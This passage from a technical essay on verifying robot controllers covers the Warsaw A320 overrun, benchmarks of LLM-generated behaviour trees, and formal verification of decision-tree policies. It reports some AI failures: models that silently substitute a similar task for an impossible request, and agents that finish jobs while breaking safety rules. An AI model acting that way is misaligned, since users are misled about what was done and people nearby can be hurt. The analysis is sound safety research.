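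Shankar and colleagues rely on their robot's own limits for physical safety, so they in effect assume that it already meets the condition. It may be possible to build such a robot, but showing that one exists requires a table like the one above, with measured delays and braking distances.

Limits can also make a robot less useful. Making 0.8 m/s safe by standoff alone would require every standoff to be longer than 1.04 m. At low speed the robot would then stop at least 90 cm away, too far for the user to reach her glass.

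### A machine with no setting that is always safe

Limits on the settings can't guarantee safety when every setting is dangerous in some state. Stopping is nearly always safe for a slow robot on wheels (unless its arm is already pressing on somebody). A landing airliner, by contrast, may need both its ground spoilers and its thrust reversers to stop in time. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after landing to destroy lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, while thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust is catastrophic in the air, as O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements* explains in an extract from a software engineering textbook.

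Safety therefore depends on a rule that distinguishes air from ground. When Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in a rainstorm on 14 September 1993, this rule kept the spoilers and reversers locked for nine seconds while the aircraft sped along the runway. The aircraft ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died, and 51 were seriously injured.

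Engineers wrote the rule, not a language model. But the accident is a well-documented case of a rule with good form and bad consequences, because the flight recorders captured almost every step. The official account is Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). Its description of the rule comes to this:

```
Spoilers, if selected, extend when
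      both main landing gear struts are compressed
   or the wheels on both main landing gears turn faster than 72 knots

Reversers, if selected, deploy when
      both main landing gear struts are compressed
```

The struts are the shock absorbers above the wheels, and compressing one takes a load of at least 6.3 tonnes. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which required the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

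These rules would easily pass a structural check. They have two true-or-false conditions, and all four combinations give a definite answer for both devices.

### Nine seconds on the runway

The Warsaw commission reconstructed the landing second by second. A speed of 170 knots is about 315 km/h, and the runway was 2,800 m long.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
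|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | pilot selects full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | left main gear registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | aircraft leaves the runway |

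The pilot tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched. When nothing happened, he asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work about four seconds after the left gear registered contact. The commission calculated that by then the aircraft would have needed about 310 m more runway to stop. The aircraft had covered 755 m during the nine seconds.

The condition on the struts stayed false for two reasons. The pilot had banked to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels landed well before the left. The aircraft was also moving so fast that its wings still carried most of its weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that about 9 tonnes rested on the wheels when the nose came down. This was enough to compress one strut but not two. He calculates that even with the wings level, the second strut would have taken about four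 seconds to compress.

The alternative condition, on wheel speed, failed because of water on the runway. A storm had left a layer several millimetres deep in places, and three of the four main tyres were considerably worn. A fast, lightly loaded tyre can ride up on the water and slide without turning properly, which pilots call aquaplaning. Leyman thinks this happened throughout the landing run and that the official inquiry underestimated it.

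So the two conditions offered less protection than they appeared to. The second was an alternative for cases where the struts did not compress, but the excess speed that kept weight off the struts also helped the tyres to aquaplane, and neither condition was met.

### The software met its specification

The left strut was uncompressed, and nothing in the accident reports suggests that a sensor misread either strut. The mistake was treating "both struts compressed or all wheels turning fast" as equivalent to "on the ground", which is true of nearly all landings but not this one.

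According to O'Reilly, the inquiry showed that the braking software had worked as specified and that the control system contained no errors. The aircraft was in working order and certified as airworthy. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) points out that the certification rules did not require a mathematical proof of such software. But a proof that the program matched its specification would presumably have succeeded, and the aircraft would still have left the runway.

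A careful study of form can uncover many defects, as Ladkin showed by translating the pilots' manual for the braking system into logical diagrams. A list of conditions for switching off the automatic brakes had no "and" or "or" between some of its items. The manual described pressing the same button as both arming and disarming the system. Another sentence, taken literally, meant that releasing the parking brake would disable all the other braking modes.

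These are real defects, and a pilot could misread any of them. The problem at Warsaw was harder to see. The manual's condition for extending the spoilers after landing was "MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). This looks like an ideal atomic condition, a single observable event that has either happened or not. A reader can't tell from the phrase that touchdown means a load of 6.3 tonnes on each of two struts, or how long that might take on a wet runway in a tailwind.

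In his later essay on the accident, Ladkin argues that a system can have a specification fault as well as a software or hardware fault. Warsaw seems a clear example, since moving the rule from software into hardware, or writing it in a safer programming language, would have made no difference.

### How much was the rule to blame?

The rule was one cause, but the commission mainly blamed "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew". Air traffic control had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, so the crew added about 20 knots to their approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed this if the runway was long enough, but Airbus's manual allowed an increase of only 15 knots.

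The tower's wind report was also out of date. It described a light wind that would have been partly a headwind, but a front was crossing the airport, and the aircraft touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The cockpit instruments displayed the tailwind, but the crew didn't act on it. They had switched off the weather radar, and they continued with the landing when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It may not have helped that the pilot flying was a captain under examination after 90 days away from flying, and that the examining captain beside him gave him what the commission considered too much independence.

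Leyman estimated that the aircraft needed 3,160 m from the start of the runway to stop, and then recalculated the distance with single factors changed. Without the delay to the brakes and spoilers, it would have needed 2,745 m and just stayed on the runway. If the crew had kept to the limits in Lufthansa's manual and landed with level wings, both struts would have compressed promptly and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 m. Without aquaplaning, it would have stopped in around 2,350 m. Correcting any one of these would have prevented the accident, so he sees little point in singling out one cause.

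His figures also show that the rule worked only up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed, 3 knots more than Lufthansa's manual allowed. Gusts could easily exceed that 3-knot margin, and the aircraft was flying about 29 knots above normal when it came down through 50 feet, just past the start of the runway. The 23-knot limit follows from the weight of the aircraft, the lift of its wings and the stiffness of its struts, so reading the rule alone would not reveal it.

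Leyman, who had worked on the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, disputes that unwanted behaviour always means a faulty design. Ladkin reports his view that a system can't tolerate every departure from its limits, and that its designers may reasonably expect people to operate it properly. This is a fair defence of an aircraft flown by two captains with more than 1,400 hours each on the type. It would be much weaker for a robot in the home of someone who is paralysed, because the user has no training in the robot's limits and may be unable to correct it.

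Before the inquiry finished, an Airbus vice-president said in The Independent's *Air landing systems may be flawed* that there was no sign of a design problem, and a Lufthansa spokesman said there was no sign of pilot error. The inquiry criticised the crew's decisions, the design of the braking logic and the landing distance information in Lufthansa's manual.

### What changed afterwards

The crew could not override the lock, even in an emergency. The commission recommended that Airbus study whether to add an override for the spoilers and reversers. An override could help on a wet runway but might also operate by mistake in the air. The commission also asked Lufthansa to add corrections to its landing distances for approaches at increased speed. According to Leyman, who heard this informally, Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather.

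The rule itself also changed. In August 1996, nearly three years after the accident, France's civil aviation authority, DGAC, issued *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), which gave airlines twelve months to activate a new function. The American version, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), explains that the function partly extends the spoilers when only one main landing gear is compressed. The stated purpose of both directives is to avoid delays in slowing down after landing in strong crosswinds or on contaminated runways. The FAA estimated the cost at $1,020 per aircraft, for about 17 hours of work on the wiring.

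With phased lift dumping, the spoilers extend partly when the first strut compresses. This reduces lift and puts more weight on the wheels, which helps to compress the second strut. As Leyman understood the change, extending the spoilers only partly at this stage leaves the aircraft with enough performance to abandon the landing and climb away safely.

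## Behaviour tree generators: valid files and failed tasks

An invented robot and one aircraft accident can show that well-formed rules sometimes fail, but not how often. Teams that build behaviour tree generators have measured the failure rate, at least for ordinary tasks such as visiting waypoints and stacking blocks. Several report both how many of a system's files were valid and how many tasks the robot completed.

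### BTGenBot: repairing the file

In *BTGenBot*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) small language models on about 600 behaviour trees from open-source robotics projects. They then gave the models nine tasks, from visiting a list of locations to assembling an object from parts at several stations. A file counted as syntactically correct if Groot2, a standard editor for behaviour trees, recognised it. They then used their own validator to test whether the tree solved the task, which was possible only for tasks with a known solution.

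The best model was a fine-tuned version of Meta's LlamaChat. Given only the task description, it produced eight valid files out of nine, but none of the trees worked. With one worked example in the prompt, it again produced eight valid files, and four of the trees worked. Most of the failures without an example came from parameters in the wrong format, which the Groot2 check evidently did not detect.

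An earlier round with seven of the tasks gave an even wider spread. Human experts judged whether each tree had the right flow of steps, ignoring its syntax. Two of the fine-tuned set-ups, CodeLlama without an example and LlamaChat with one, each produced six valid files out of seven. The experts approved all seven of CodeLlama's trees but only one of LlamaChat's.

The team also wrote a simple program to repair the trees. It deletes actions that the robot doesn't have, removes extra parameters from the remaining actions, and deletes any sequence left empty. In one tree, it removed a goal position that the model had attached to an action called "moveToNewConfiguration". After these repairs, seven of LlamaChat's nine trees passed the validator, up from four. CodeLlama's score stayed at three.

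Deleting unknown actions seems a risky way to make a file valid, and rejecting the file would be safer. Izzo and colleagues found that the models sometimes invented an action to express a condition in the request, such as skipping a location that becomes unreachable, and that these trees worked once the invented action was removed. But if a model writes "WaitForPersonToPass" and the robot has no such action, the same repair would produce a valid tree that makes the robot drive on without waiting.

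### BTGenBot-2: fewer errors, and harder ones to detect

The group's 2026 system, BTGenBot-2, does reject such files and makes the model try again. Izzo and colleagues tested it on 52 navigation and manipulation tasks in NVIDIA's robot simulator, Isaac Sim. Without the system's error-recovery module or an example in the prompt, the model wrote 50 valid files and completed 44 tasks. At least six of the eight failures therefore came from valid files.

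Given one example, BTGenBot-2 wrote 51 valid files and completed 48 of 52 tasks. The paper reports a success rate of 92.38%, although the correct figure is 92.31%. Two much larger proprietary models, GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1, were also given one example. They wrote 48 and 47 valid files, and each completed 44 tasks. BTGenBot-2's lead came from the 16 hard tasks, of which it completed 14 and the other two completed nine and eight. All three systems wrote more valid files than they completed tasks. This matters more than the ranking, because both proprietary models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them.

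The error-recovery module has two parts. The first checks each new file for valid syntax and permitted actions before the robot moves. The second acts during the run if an action or condition fails and nothing in the tree deals with the failure. It records what happened, asks the model for a new branch, checks the branch's form and inserts it into the tree.

With the module and one example, all 52 files were valid and the robot completed 51 tasks. With the module but no example, all 52 files were again valid, but five tasks failed. The five failed trees had correct syntax and used only permitted actions, so a stricter version of the same check would not have prevented the failures. Three human experts had also judged by majority vote whether each tree's logic matched its task. They approved 49 of the 52, so at least two trees passed both the structural check and the expert review but still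 failed.

Approval of the original tree doesn't cover a branch added during a run, as with any rewritten controller. The repair also starts only if some part of the tree reports a failure. If the robot puts a pan on the wrong shelf, every action may still report success, so the repair may never start.

The team ran only the 18 easy tasks on physical robots. The robots completed 17 when allowed up to three attempts at each, and all 18 with error recovery.

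### How strict is the structural check?

Some of the gap between validity and success comes from weak checks. Adami, Tubaldo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision*. Their model writes a behaviour tree in JSON from a photograph of a table and an instruction such as "stack the yellow cylinder on the green cylinder". They trained 18 versions and gave each the same 20 requests. For each version, they separately counted the files that were valid JSON, the files with key errors (a required field missing, or a field that shouldn't be there), and the trees that physically completed the task.

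In one version, all 20 files were valid JSON, but 12 had key errors and only the other eight trees worked. A check for the right fields would have caught every failure. Another version produced 20 valid files, with 20 key errors and no working trees, even though it had by far the lowest training error.

A third version, trained on 8,000 of the 10,000 example scenes, produced 20 valid files with no key errors. It also followed all the team's rules for the task, such as approaching an object from above before grasping it, but six of its 20 trees still failed. The best version completed all 20 tasks, which shows that the gap between valid files and completed tasks can close on requests similar to those in the training data.

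Battistini, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Behavior Tree Generation*, found a similar difference between checks. Before fine-tuning, one of their models wrote well-formed XML 83% of the time, but none of its files were valid for BehaviorTree.CPP, the standard library for running such trees. After fine-tuning, all its files passed both checks. Another of their fine-tuned models also produced only valid files, and it completed 87% of a separate set of simulated household tasks. An engineer therefore learns little from a claim that every file is valid without knowing what was checked.

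### Better models, and a case where validity misleads

Newer models have narrowed the gap considerably. In Salfity, Anderson and Pryor's *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (2026), a language model retrieves a list of the robot's skills, their parameters and the permitted control nodes from the robot's software. It then writes a tree, which the software either accepts or rejects with an error message. The model can retry up to five times. In some runs the software also supplies templates for common patterns, such as searching several places in turn.

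With templates, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote a valid tree on its first attempt for all 110 simulated tasks and completed 106 of them. Without templates, it completed 101.

Without templates, Gemma 4, a smaller open model from Google, eventually wrote a valid tree for all 50 tasks with varied wording, but only 25 of the trees worked. With templates, it never wrote a valid tree for three of the tasks, but 41 trees worked. Choosing the set-up that produced more valid files would therefore have led to nearly three times as many failures.

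The table compares some of these results. The tasks differ so much in difficulty that the rows don't rank the systems.

| System | Valid files | Tasks completed | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izzo and colleagues: BTGenBot (LlamaChat), one example | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 | team's own validator |
| Izzo and colleagues: BTGenBot-2, one example | 51 of 52 | 48 of 52 | simulator |
| The same, with error recovery | 52 of 52 | 51 of 52 | simulator |
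| Adami and colleagues: version trained on 8,000 scenes | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | physical robot |
| Salfity and colleagues: Gemma 4, no templates, varied wording | 50 of 50 after retries | 25 of 50 | simulator |
| Salfity and colleagues: Sonnet 4.6, with templates | 110 of 110 | 106 of 110 | simulator |

Using another language model to score the trees may not fill the gap. *Code-BT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of generating trees for 24 household tasks. One model scored each tree out of 100 for its logic, task completion, robustness and other qualities, while a separate simulator tested whether the tree worked. The share of working trees ranged from 8% to 88% across methods, but the average scores all fell between 77 and 83. With the DeepSeek model as generator, the method with the most working trees (88%) got a lower average score than one with 38%. The simulator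 was itself based on a language model, so the pass rates are uncertain too, but scores this close together would be little help in deciding which trees to trust.

### How a well-formed tree fails

Adami and colleagues describe several failures in detail. They asked their best model to switch the positions of two cylinders, a kind of task that was not in its training data. A robot with one arm has to put the first cylinder somewhere else before it can move the second:

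```
What the task needs                       What the model wrote
1. move green to a spare place            1. pick up green
2. move yellow to green's old place       2. put it where yellow is
3. move green to yellow's old place
```

The model identified both cylinders correctly and used only permitted actions, but it wrote a plan for something close to stacking, which was common in its training data. As with the relabelled speed trees, nothing in the form of the file distinguishes this plan from a correct one.

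A second failure involved a missing precondition. When the team replaced the gripper in the robot's description with a suction cup, the model adopted the new action names. But it put the command to switch on the vacuum at the start of the tree, while the arm was still in its home position, even though suction works only once the cup is touching something.

The model also invented objects. When the team asked it to put "the black object" on "the white object" in a scene that contained neither, it wrote a tree for a black cylinder and a white cube, with names in the correct format. Adami and colleagues call such a plan "intrinsically safe" because the first condition, which checks for the black cylinder, would fail and stop the tree before the arm moved.

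This is probably right for their robot, but it depends on details outside the tree. In the team's standard pattern, a condition that tests whether the arm has reached the object sits beside a command to move there. Even for a real object, this condition is false until the arm arrives, so the robot must stop because the software rejects any command to move to an object with no known position. If the software substituted the nearest match, the arm would go to the wrong object. Checking every name against the list of objects in the scene would be simple to add and would catch this error before the run. Adami and colleagues checked their trees by hand and leave formal verification to future work.

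Of the 25 trees that failed in Gemma 4's run without templates, 15 ended in an error or timed out. A typical cause is trying to pick something up while the gripper is full. The other ten ran to the end without reporting a problem but did not complete the task. A runtime monitor, meaning software that watches the robot and stops it when a stated condition is violated, would miss those ten if it only checked for error reports.

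Salfity and colleagues also tried ten requests that the robot could not carry out, and counted a success only if the model wrote no tree. The models refused five to seven of the ten. For most of the rest, they wrote a valid tree for a similar task that was possible. When asked to call the elevator, for example, a model might send the robot to wait by it. That substitution does little harm, but a user who asks for something safety-related, such as a spoken warning, could wrongly believe that the robot is doing it.

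A behaviour's name isn't evidence of its effect either. In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026), a language model wrote behaviour tree nodes for a four-legged robot, each intended to improve a particular measure of navigation. In one stage of the study, researchers tested ten such nodes in simulated mazes. None both improved its intended measure and completed the task.

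### Task failure and harm

All these success rates count completed tasks, so they don't measure safety. A failed task is often harmless, as when a robot stops halfway across the kitchen, and a robot that clips a wheelchair on its way to the counter may still complete its task.

The tests mostly can't distinguish these cases. In their simulated tasks, Salfity and colleagues compare the state of the world before and after each run, so what the robot does in between affects the score only if it changes the final state. Battistini and colleagues leave out movement altogether. In their simulator, the command to navigate to an object teleports the robot there, and grasping attaches the object to its hand. This is a sensible way to make sure that every failure comes from the plan, but it can't show whether the robot would hit someone while moving.

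A few benchmarks score safety and success together. *BeSafe-Bench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI agents on ordinary tasks on websites, phones and simulated robots, each with an added safety risk. Even the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks safely. In the worst case, 41% of tasks ended with the job done and a safety violation, and all of these would count as good results if only success were scored. These percentages don't carry over to fixed behaviour trees on everyday errands, because the agents choose their actions as they go and every task deliberately included a hazard.

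*IS-Bench* (2025), which covers household tasks for simulated robots, also found a large gap between completing a task and completing it safely. Prompting the models to reason about safety made them behave more safely but complete 9.4% fewer tasks on average. The models were much better at avoiding a hazard when the prompt stated the safety conditions, and the researchers concluded that the models' main weakness was recognising risks for themselves.

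## Decision trees tested against a model of the physics

Running a robot on 52 or 110 tasks shows only what happened on those tasks. For decision trees, researchers have proved results that cover every starting point, though mostly in toy problems such as moving a video game paddle, balancing a pole on a cart, and getting a small car out of a valley.

These trees came from reinforcement learning, not a language model. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours the ones that earn more reward. The proof method doesn't depend on how the tree was made, because the verifier's only inputs are the finished tree, the physics and the property to prove. König and colleagues state that VESPA makes no assumptions about where a tree came from. Siboni and colleagues checked steel-rolling controllers written by a language model with Z3, a program that researchers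 had already used on learned trees in 2018.

### A Pong paddle that missed near the edge

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed a method called VIPER because neural networks are so hard to verify. They first trained a neural network to do a task, then trained a decision tree to imitate it, concentrating on the moments when a wrong move would have the worst consequences.

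One task was a simplified version of the video game Pong. A paddle moves along the bottom of the screen, and a ball bounces off the paddle and the other three sides. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle. Over 50 games, the neural network averaged the maximum score of 250 steps without a miss. The tree that imitated it had only 31 nodes and also played perfectly.

A game of Pong can go on for ever, so Bastani and colleagues used induction. They tried to prove that a ball starting in the top half of the screen (Y₀) always gets back there within 40 steps:

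s₀ ∈ Y₀ ⇒ sₜ ∈ Y₀ for some t from 1 to 40

The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit up or down per step, so 40 steps is enough for the slowest ball to go down and come back. If the statement is true, it applies again each time the ball returns, and the paddle never loses.

They then gave Z3 the opposite statement, that some ball starts in the top half and does not come back in time. Z3 takes a set of equations and inequalities and either finds numbers that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Here, any numbers it finds describe a game the paddle loses, and a proof that none exist means the paddle can't lose.

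Z3 found a losing game. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth indecisively and miss it. The team examined this counterexample by hand and came up with two repairs, either of which was enough:

- They added a question at the top of the tree, which picks a safer move in the region where the tree had been choosing badly.
- They left the tree alone and made the paddle one unit longer, 9 units instead of 8.

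They ran Z3 again after each repair, and both times it proved that the paddle never loses. Every check took less than five seconds.

The original neural network did not lose from that starting position, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it lost from others. In tests on the full Atari version of Pong, they calculated how far the inputs could shift before a policy changed its move. For a tree with 769 nodes, each calculation took under three seconds. For a neural network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four inputs and had not finished the fifth after an hour. They could not prove that the tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no equations for how that game works.

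### Ten steps of balancing a pole

The second problem is cart-pole, a standard exercise in control. A pole is hinged to a cart on a track, and the policy pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

Bastani and colleagues found that a tree with a single question could keep the pole up for all 200 steps of a test. Z3 then proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. A step usually lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers a fifth of a second.

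The proof also uses simplified physics. The team replaced the sines and cosines in the true equations with straight lines, which are a good approximation while the pole is nearly upright. They did not include the approximation error in the proof, so it applies only to the simplified equations.

In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) avoid this weakness in a related problem by enclosing the cosine curve between two straight lines. Any result that holds for everything between the lines also holds for the curve.

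They also show why it is hard to verify more than ten steps with a single formula, which needs a new copy of the physics and the policy for every step. On cart-pole, they could not verify any of their controllers this way beyond ten steps within 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours). They got to 25 steps by working forwards one step at a time and keeping only a simple shape that encloses all the states reached so far. This method is called reachability analysis, and VESPA uses a version designed for decision trees.

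Checking a sequence of steps is much harder than checking single decisions, a distinction that *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) emphasises. A check on single decisions can prove that a robot never chooses to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are noisy. The robot could pass this check and still crash because it was already going too fast to stop. The steel-rolling proofs by Siboni and colleagues cover only single decisions.

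### One step of reachability analysis

A very small tree shows how the method works. Schilling and colleagues use this one for cart-pole in a conference talk:

```
if angle <= -0.014                    then push left
else if angular velocity <= -0.201    then push left
else                                       push right
```

Angles are in radians, and a negative angle means the pole leans left. The pole counts as fallen at 0.2094, or 12 degrees. Suppose the pole starts at any angle from −0.05 to 0.05 (about 3 degrees either way), with any angular velocity in the same range. On a graph of angle against angular velocity, these starting states fill a square, which the verifier treats as one object. We can ignore the cart here because its position and velocity affect neither the tree nor the pole. A full check would also confirm that the cart stays on its track.

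One step of the analysis has four parts:

1. **Split the box along the tree's thresholds.** The threshold at −0.014 cuts the square in two. In the left piece the tree pushes left. In the right piece the angular velocity is always above −0.201, so the tree pushes right.
2. **Apply each piece's action.** A push to the left swings the pole to the right, and the other way round. Each push changes the angular velocity by about 0.29.
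3. **Enlarge the result.** The verifier draws a new box around everywhere the piece could have gone. It rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that no state is lost to rounding.
4. **Test the new boxes against the safe set.** If part of a box lies outside, the verifier stops and reports it.

| | Left piece | Right piece |
|---|---|---|
| Angle before | −0.050 to −0.014 | −0.014 to 0.050 |
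| Action | push left | push right |
| Angle after | −0.051 to −0.013 | −0.015 to 0.051 |
| Angular velocity after | 0.22 to 0.34 | −0.35 to −0.22 |

Both new boxes are well inside the limit of 0.2094, so the first step is safe. The verifier then repeats this for each box. Both cross the threshold at −0.014 again, so the second step has four pieces. To slow this growth, VESPA discards duplicates and any box that lies entirely inside another with the same action. This loses nothing, because the larger box already covers the smaller one.

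The rounding in the third part matters because a tiny difference can put a state on the wrong side of a threshold. Such a difference stalled the best steel-rolling controller. In one run, Siboni and colleagues gave it a target thickness of 2 mm, and it rolled the slab down to 5.400015 mm. The largest reduction allowed was 3.4 mm, and the finishing rule applied only if the rest could be removed in one pass, so the slab was 0.000015 mm too thick. The controller instead requested a pass of 0.5 mm, which the simulator ignored because it was under 1 mm. Nothing had changed, so the controller repeated the request until the run ended.

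### Why "safe" is a proof and "unsafe" may be a false alarm

Each enlargement only adds states, so every state the modelled system can reach is inside one of the boxes. If no box leaves the safe set, no reachable state does either, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof.

The boxes also contain states that can't occur. In the right-hand column of the table, the pole can reach an angle of −0.015 only if it started at −0.014 with an angular velocity of −0.05. The push would then give it an angular velocity of about −0.35. So the pole can't be at −0.015 with an angular velocity of −0.22, although that combination is a corner of the box. The verifier follows this impossible state along with the real ones. If the impossible state leads to a fall, the verdict is "unsafe", even if every real state is safe.

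König and colleagues measured how much their cart-pole boxes grow in this way. The median excess in a single step is at most 0.02% of the box's width. But when the excess carries a box just over a threshold that the real states don't reach, it produces an extra piece with a different action, and these pieces accumulate over many steps. To test the effect, the team split some of the starting regions that had led to a violation into 16 smaller boxes each and ran the verifier again. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe past the step at which the original had failed. Many of the first alarms therefore came at least partly from the size of the boxes.

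A verifier's alarm can be hard to interpret even after extensive testing. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) had a controller for a simulated car that did nothing unsafe in 1,000 trial runs, but their verifier reported a possible violation after three steps. They could not tell whether this was a false alarm or a rare failure that the trials had missed. They changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space, after which the verifier certified it as safe. The whole repair took 42 seconds. This seems a sensible way to treat an alarm when changes are easy to make, since the engineer gets a proof whether or not the alarm was real.

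A "safe" verdict is only as reliable as the verifier. When Siboni and colleagues ran their audit on all 174 controllers, they found a bug in it. If the audit couldn't translate a piece of code for Z3, it kept an old value in its place, so it had "proved" one property for 63 controllers by treating a varying quantity as a constant. The team fixed the bug, withdrew those proofs and concluded that verification tools need tests of their own.

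### Six trees with near-perfect scores

VESPA's most useful result for anyone who relies on testing concerns six cart-pole policies, three made with VIPER and three with the newer SYMPOL. König and colleagues chose them because they averaged at least 490 out of 500 over 30 runs. The score is the number of steps before the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so in this game a high score should mean safe behaviour.

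The verifier proved all six policies safe for ten steps, the same length as the 2018 proof. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. Some of these verdicts may be false alarms, and some of the checks ran out of memory before reaching a verdict. But for two of the six, the team found actual runs in which the policy failed before step 200.

One of those two failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starting states. Its failure rate is therefore about p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 8.3 million. The chance that 1,000 test runs would include at least one failure is

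1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00012

or 0.012%. If 8,000 teams each tested this tree 1,000 times, about one of them would see it fail. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a team would need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 25 million runs

This applies the 3/n rule from the 42 beliefs in reverse, dividing three by the failure rate to get the number of tests. A run of 200 steps takes four seconds, so the tests would take more than three years nonstop on a physical cart.

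A failure rate of one in 8.3 million wouldn't matter for a toy, but a company with 10,000 machines that each started 100 times a day would see a failure about every eight days. The rate also holds only if all starting states are equally likely. A machine installed so that it always started in a state that leads to failure would fail every time. A proof that covers the whole starting region doesn't depend on how often each state comes up.

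Sampling confirmed these failures, which is a fair argument for testing. The team also tried to verify 21 trees made with VIPER, including the three above, and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. For 20 of the 21, they found real failures by sampling 100 million starting states. If a simulator is that fast, sampling is a good way to find faults and to sort real failures from false alarms. But it can't show that no faults remain, and few teams could run 100 million trials of a robot moving around a kitchen.

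### Why the average hides the failure

An average score combines runs from all the starting states, so a handful of bad runs barely changes it when there are millions of good ones. König and colleagues found that ranking the six trees by average score gave a different order from ranking them by how long they could be proved safe.

Gross (2026) reports a more extreme case in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. Here a language model did write the policy, a small neural network, by writing its numerical weights directly instead of training it. The network controlled a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. Gross wrote this requirement in temporal logic and used model checking, an exhaustive automatic search of a system model, to calculate the probability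 that the taxi would meet it.

In one run, the first network chose an optimal action in 37.9% of states, yet met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then revised the network using a list of its mistakes. The revised network chose an optimal action in 98.4% of states but met the requirement with probability 0.

The percentage counts every state equally, including those the taxi never reaches, which explains both results. The first network made its mistakes in states where they did no harm. The second made far fewer, but at least one was on the taxi's route, which was enough to break the requirement. Gross gave the model the result of the check, and its next revision met the requirement again.

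### Training on the failures

When VESPA can't prove a tree safe, it uses the counterexamples to train the tree further. It works backwards from the failure through the actions that led there, ten steps in cart-pole, and starts half of the new training runs from that earlier region. Starting at the moment of failure would be too late, because the pole is already falling and no push will save it. The other half of the runs start from the usual states, so that the tree doesn't lose what it has already learned. The verifier then checks the new tree from the beginning.

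In mountain car, the policy has to drive a weak car out of a valley by rocking back and forth to build up speed. König and colleagues could prove that their initial trees succeeded from only 56% of the starting region on average. After at most five rounds of training, they had a proof for the entire region in 53 of 60 runs. Without the counterexamples, the same procedure led to a full proof in 46 of 60 runs, so the counterexamples helped, but much of the improvement came from training more and keeping the better trees.

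The 60 runs started from only six different policies, trained repeatedly with different random numbers. In this problem, "safe" has the unusual meaning that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every starting position. This guarantees progress, which the steel-rolling specifications did not, but it doesn't guarantee that the car avoids anything on the way.

False alarms were rare in mountain car. The team looked at 2,737 small starting regions for which the original trees had no proof, and found a real failure in 98.6% of them.

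Cart-pole was harder. Training raised the average length of the proofs from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7, which is still less than two seconds. No run reached 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs, the verifier ran out of memory on an NVIDIA H200, a powerful data-centre chip, so the true figures may be higher. The trees' average score in the game also fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues think this is because the new training runs stopped at step 200, while the score counts up to 500.

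### From a cart and a pole to a kitchen

These proofs are about nine times longer than the 2018 proofs, and they use the full equations of motion. Extending them from cart-pole to the assistive robot in Pittsburgh would still be a large step.

The main practical obstacle is the number of dimensions. The verifier works well on mountain car, which has two, but runs out of memory on cart-pole, which has four. A wheeled robot needs four dimensions for its position, heading and speed alone, and its arm or the user's wheelchair would add more. Kresse and colleagues, whose test problems are also small, call scaling to more dimensions the most important challenge for future work.

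This kind of verification also requires equations for the dynamics. Textbooks give them for a cart and a pole, but nobody has them for a wheelchair footrest catching on the robot's base. VESPA checks the state only at each step, so it can miss a violation between steps, as with the drone that briefly left its corridor. Kresse and colleagues close this gap by also enclosing every state the system passes through between decisions.

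A proof does not always need a time limit. The Pong proof has none because it uses induction. Kresse and colleagues also avoid one for a car that follows another car. At some point, all the boxes for the next step fit inside the boxes for the current one, so no new states can arise and the proof holds indefinitely. A proof that does have a limit guarantees nothing beyond it. Gross had six taxi networks that were certain to complete two jobs, but when he checked them on three jobs, two of the six had no chance of finishing the third.

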